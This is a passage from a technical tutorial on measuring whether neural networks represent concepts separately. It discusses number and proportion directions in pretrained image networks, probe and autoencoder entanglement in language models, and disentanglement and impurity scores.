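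They also trained a linear readout to identify which of two images had more dots, using only images in which less than half of the dots were white. They tested it on images in which more than half were white, then swapped the two sets and repeated the test. For proportion, they trained on images with up to 15 dots and tested on images with 16 or more, and vice versa. This is a version of the cross-effect test for quantities instead of concepts that are either present or absent. The table gives the results for the convolutional networks, with the value for the untrained network first. Guessing gives 50%.

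| Network | Angle | Number readout after transfer | Proportion readout after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5.8° → 31.6° | 85.8% → 92.0% | 86.3% → 87.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4° → 24.9° | 86.1% → 91.1% | 72.2% → 89.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.3° → 25.8° | 72.3% → 88.3% | 79.1% → 92.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 16.9° → 29.9° | 61.8% → 89.3% | 73.3% → 90.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.4° → 11.7° | 94.5% → 95.1% | 89.6% → 86.1% |

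Pretraining increased the angle between the number and proportion directions and improved direct linear decoding of both quantities in all 12 architectures. Cho and colleagues conclude that pretraining separates number from proportion, but it does so only relative to the untrained networks. In AlexNet, the angle is still only 31.6 degrees, a cosine of 0.85, so the strict form of the claim that they are separate is false for this pair.

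Pretraining affected transfer less consistently than it affected the angle. It improved transfer of the number readout in 11 of the 12 architectures, but of the proportion readout in only six. In gMLP-S, which is not a convolutional network, the angle rose from 0.7 to 33.3 degrees while the proportion readout fell from 91.7% to 81.0%. Because a larger angle doesn't guarantee better transfer, the readout itself also needs to be tested.

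Pretraining made a clearer difference on a harder task. When AlexNet's readout had to pick the image with more dots, using white dots on black, pretraining raised accuracy only from 84.5% to 85.4%. In the harder task, it had to pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots when the other image had more white dots in total. The untrained network was at chance, and the pretrained one reached 60.6%. An AlexNet trained on images of pure noise scored even higher on these conflicting pairs, at 72.5%, but only 52.3% on pairs where the image with the higher proportion also had more white dots. Anyone running such a test should report accuracy on both kinds of pair.

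Cho and colleagues also edited the activations of pretrained networks to change the angle by up to 15 degrees, which barely affected decoding accuracy. But when the angle was larger, removing the directions for one quantity damaged the readout of the other less. Accurate decoding therefore does not imply independence, even within one network.

Only AlexNet had the control with shuffled class labels. The angle in this control was 1.8 degrees, smaller than in the untrained network, so not all training increases the angle. However, the decoders for the control network made larger errors than a constant guess of the median. The network had therefore lost most of the readily decodable information about the dots, and its angle is weak evidence of how it separates the two quantities.

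### What tests of one concept at a time miss

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Their results do not directly concern convolutional networks, but their design would work for images. They generated sentences with four known concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), then varied the correlation between two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, in the data used to fit probes and sparse autoencoders. They kept the language models the same and tested on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

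Most methods, including supervised probes, recovered the concepts less well once the correlation exceeded about 0.5. Analysts working with photographs can use 0.5 as a rough warning level, although it comes from text and only four concepts.

Tested one at a time, the autoencoders' directions looked good, since most of them responded to only one concept. Mueller and colleagues then raised one direction at a time and measured how the model's output changed, using probes on its final layer. They define the selectivity of a direction as

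selectivity = |change in log p(target)| / Σ |change in log p(other)|

where p is a probe's estimated probability and the sum runs over the values of all the other concepts. In 11 of 12 settings, the average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the side effects together were typically three to four times as large as the intended effect. Since there were seven to nine other values, each side effect was on average a little under half the size of the intended one.

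These edits set a direction to five times the largest value it had reached in the training data, which may have pushed the models into unnatural states and exaggerated the side effects. Even so, the side effects are a reason to include columns for concepts other than the target in the cross-effect table.

The effect of raising two directions together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The first readout in the worked example is also nearly additive, since red adds 0.45 without stripes and 0.40 with them. Effects can therefore be additive even when entanglement is strong.

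Mueller and colleagues also checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. This check can miss entanglement. In the two-channel example, thresholding the projection on the striped direction at 0.8 correctly classifies all four images as striped or not. The same output matches whether the image is red in two of the four, which is chance, even though red changes the projection by 0.6.

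### Scores for disentanglement and purity

Several published scores summarise such tests in one number. The best-known set comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. One fits a probe for each of K concepts and records Rᵢⱼ, the importance of channel i for predicting concept j. Dividing by the channel's total importance gives the shares Pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of channel i is

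Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A channel's disentanglement score is 1 if the channel helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. A channel with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for two concepts scores 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of R, and is 1 if only one channel helps to predict the concept. Informativeness measures how well the probe predicts the concept.

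Disentanglement and completeness test only the claim that concepts align with channels. Eastwood and colleagues point out that an evenly mixed layer has a disentanglement of 0, even though a linear probe recovers every concept from it perfectly. A score of 0 is therefore not evidence against concept vectors. The autoencoders in the language-model study had high disentanglement, but their completeness was low because each concept was spread over many directions.

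The scores also depend on the probe. Eastwood and Williams compared two image models, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a variant called β-VAE. With linear probes, the VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and the β-VAE scored 0.66, but with random forests the order reversed, with scores of 0.86 and 0.90.

Measuring informativeness with a linear probe tests the linear claim, and measuring it with a strong non-linear probe tests the readable claim. Eastwood and colleagues add "explicitness", which is 1 if the simplest probe reaches the lowest error. If that probe is linear and predicts the value of every concept perfectly, the layer recovers the concepts up to a linear mixture, which supports the separate claim. Perfect classification would not be enough, as the example with the threshold of 0.8 shows. Larger layers tend to score higher on explicitness, which rose from 0.72 with 10 dimensions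 to 0.93 with 500 in autoencoders trained on the same images.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the score they used to test whitened axes the oracle impurity score. For k concepts, let π(i, j) be the AUC for predicting concept j from the readout of concept i alone, and π\*(i, j) the AUC for predicting it from the true label of concept i. The score is

OIS = (2/k) √( Σᵢⱼ [π(i, j) − π\*(i, j)]² )

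The oracle impurity score comes closest to testing the separate claim, but it is stricter in one way and more lenient in another. In one test, each of five concepts had a value near 1 when present and near 0 when absent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then encoded the state of the other four concepts in variations of that value no larger than 0.05. The oracle impurity score rose from 4.7% to 22.6%, while disentanglement fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%. The higher impurity score correctly shows that each value contains information about the other concepts. But a linear readout of one concept would hardly change with the others, so this layer would be adequate for many purposes.

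The score combines all pairs of concepts, so a single bad pair affects it less when there are more concepts. If one readout predicts one unrelated concept with an AUC of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and everything else is perfect, the score is 0.3 with two concepts but only 0.06 with ten. An auditor who cares about that pair needs the full table.

Their second measure, the niche impurity score, is meant to detect information about a concept that is spread over several readouts. It measures how well the readouts that are only weakly correlated with a concept can predict it together, averaging the AUC over different cut-offs for "weakly". A value near 0.5 means that they predict it no better than chance. But in the same test, even the pure version scored 66%, presumably because the concepts themselves were correlated, and the impure version scored 72%. The score is therefore hard to interpret without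 a pure baseline for the same labels.

### From rendered images to photographs

Images in which concepts vary independently usually have to be artificial, and a network trained on photographs may respond to them unusually. A low score could mean that the network treats rendered stripes differently from real ones, while a high score could come from a cue that exists only in renderings, such as perfectly sharp edges. Similarly, we cannot infer how AlexNet represents the number of sheep in a field from the angle between its directions for number and proportion in images of dots.

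The simplest check is to freeze the readouts fitted to rendered images and test them on labelled photographs, then do the reverse. Cho and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind with new dot images. They froze AlexNet's number readout and applied it to images in which the total dot area increased with the number of dots, decreased with it, or was balanced across numbers. The readout from pretrained networks remained more accurate than the one from untrained networks in all three cases.

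Analysts can also fill the four groups with photographs, choosing equal numbers for each and matching the types of object as far as possible. If red striped objects are too rare, analysts can recolour an object in a photograph or add stripes to it. This gives pairs of photographs that differ in one concept, much like the timestamps and boxes in earlier studies. Editing can leave traces, so the unedited photographs should go through the same software with a harmless change.

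Image generators can supply rare combinations, but Oikarinen and colleagues note that prompts are incomplete labels, because they mention only some of what appears in the picture. The prompt "a striped cup" may well produce a striped cup that is also red, so someone has to label every generated image for every concept in the table.

If the rendered images show no cross-effect but the photographs show a large one, the readout may depend on the objects' surroundings. For example, striped objects may appear mostly indoors and red ones mostly on streets. Photographs matter more to an auditor because the network will classify photographs, but groups of photographs are harder to balance. Before concluding that the network entangles the two concepts, the analyst should look for other differences between the groups and repeat the test with those differences removed.
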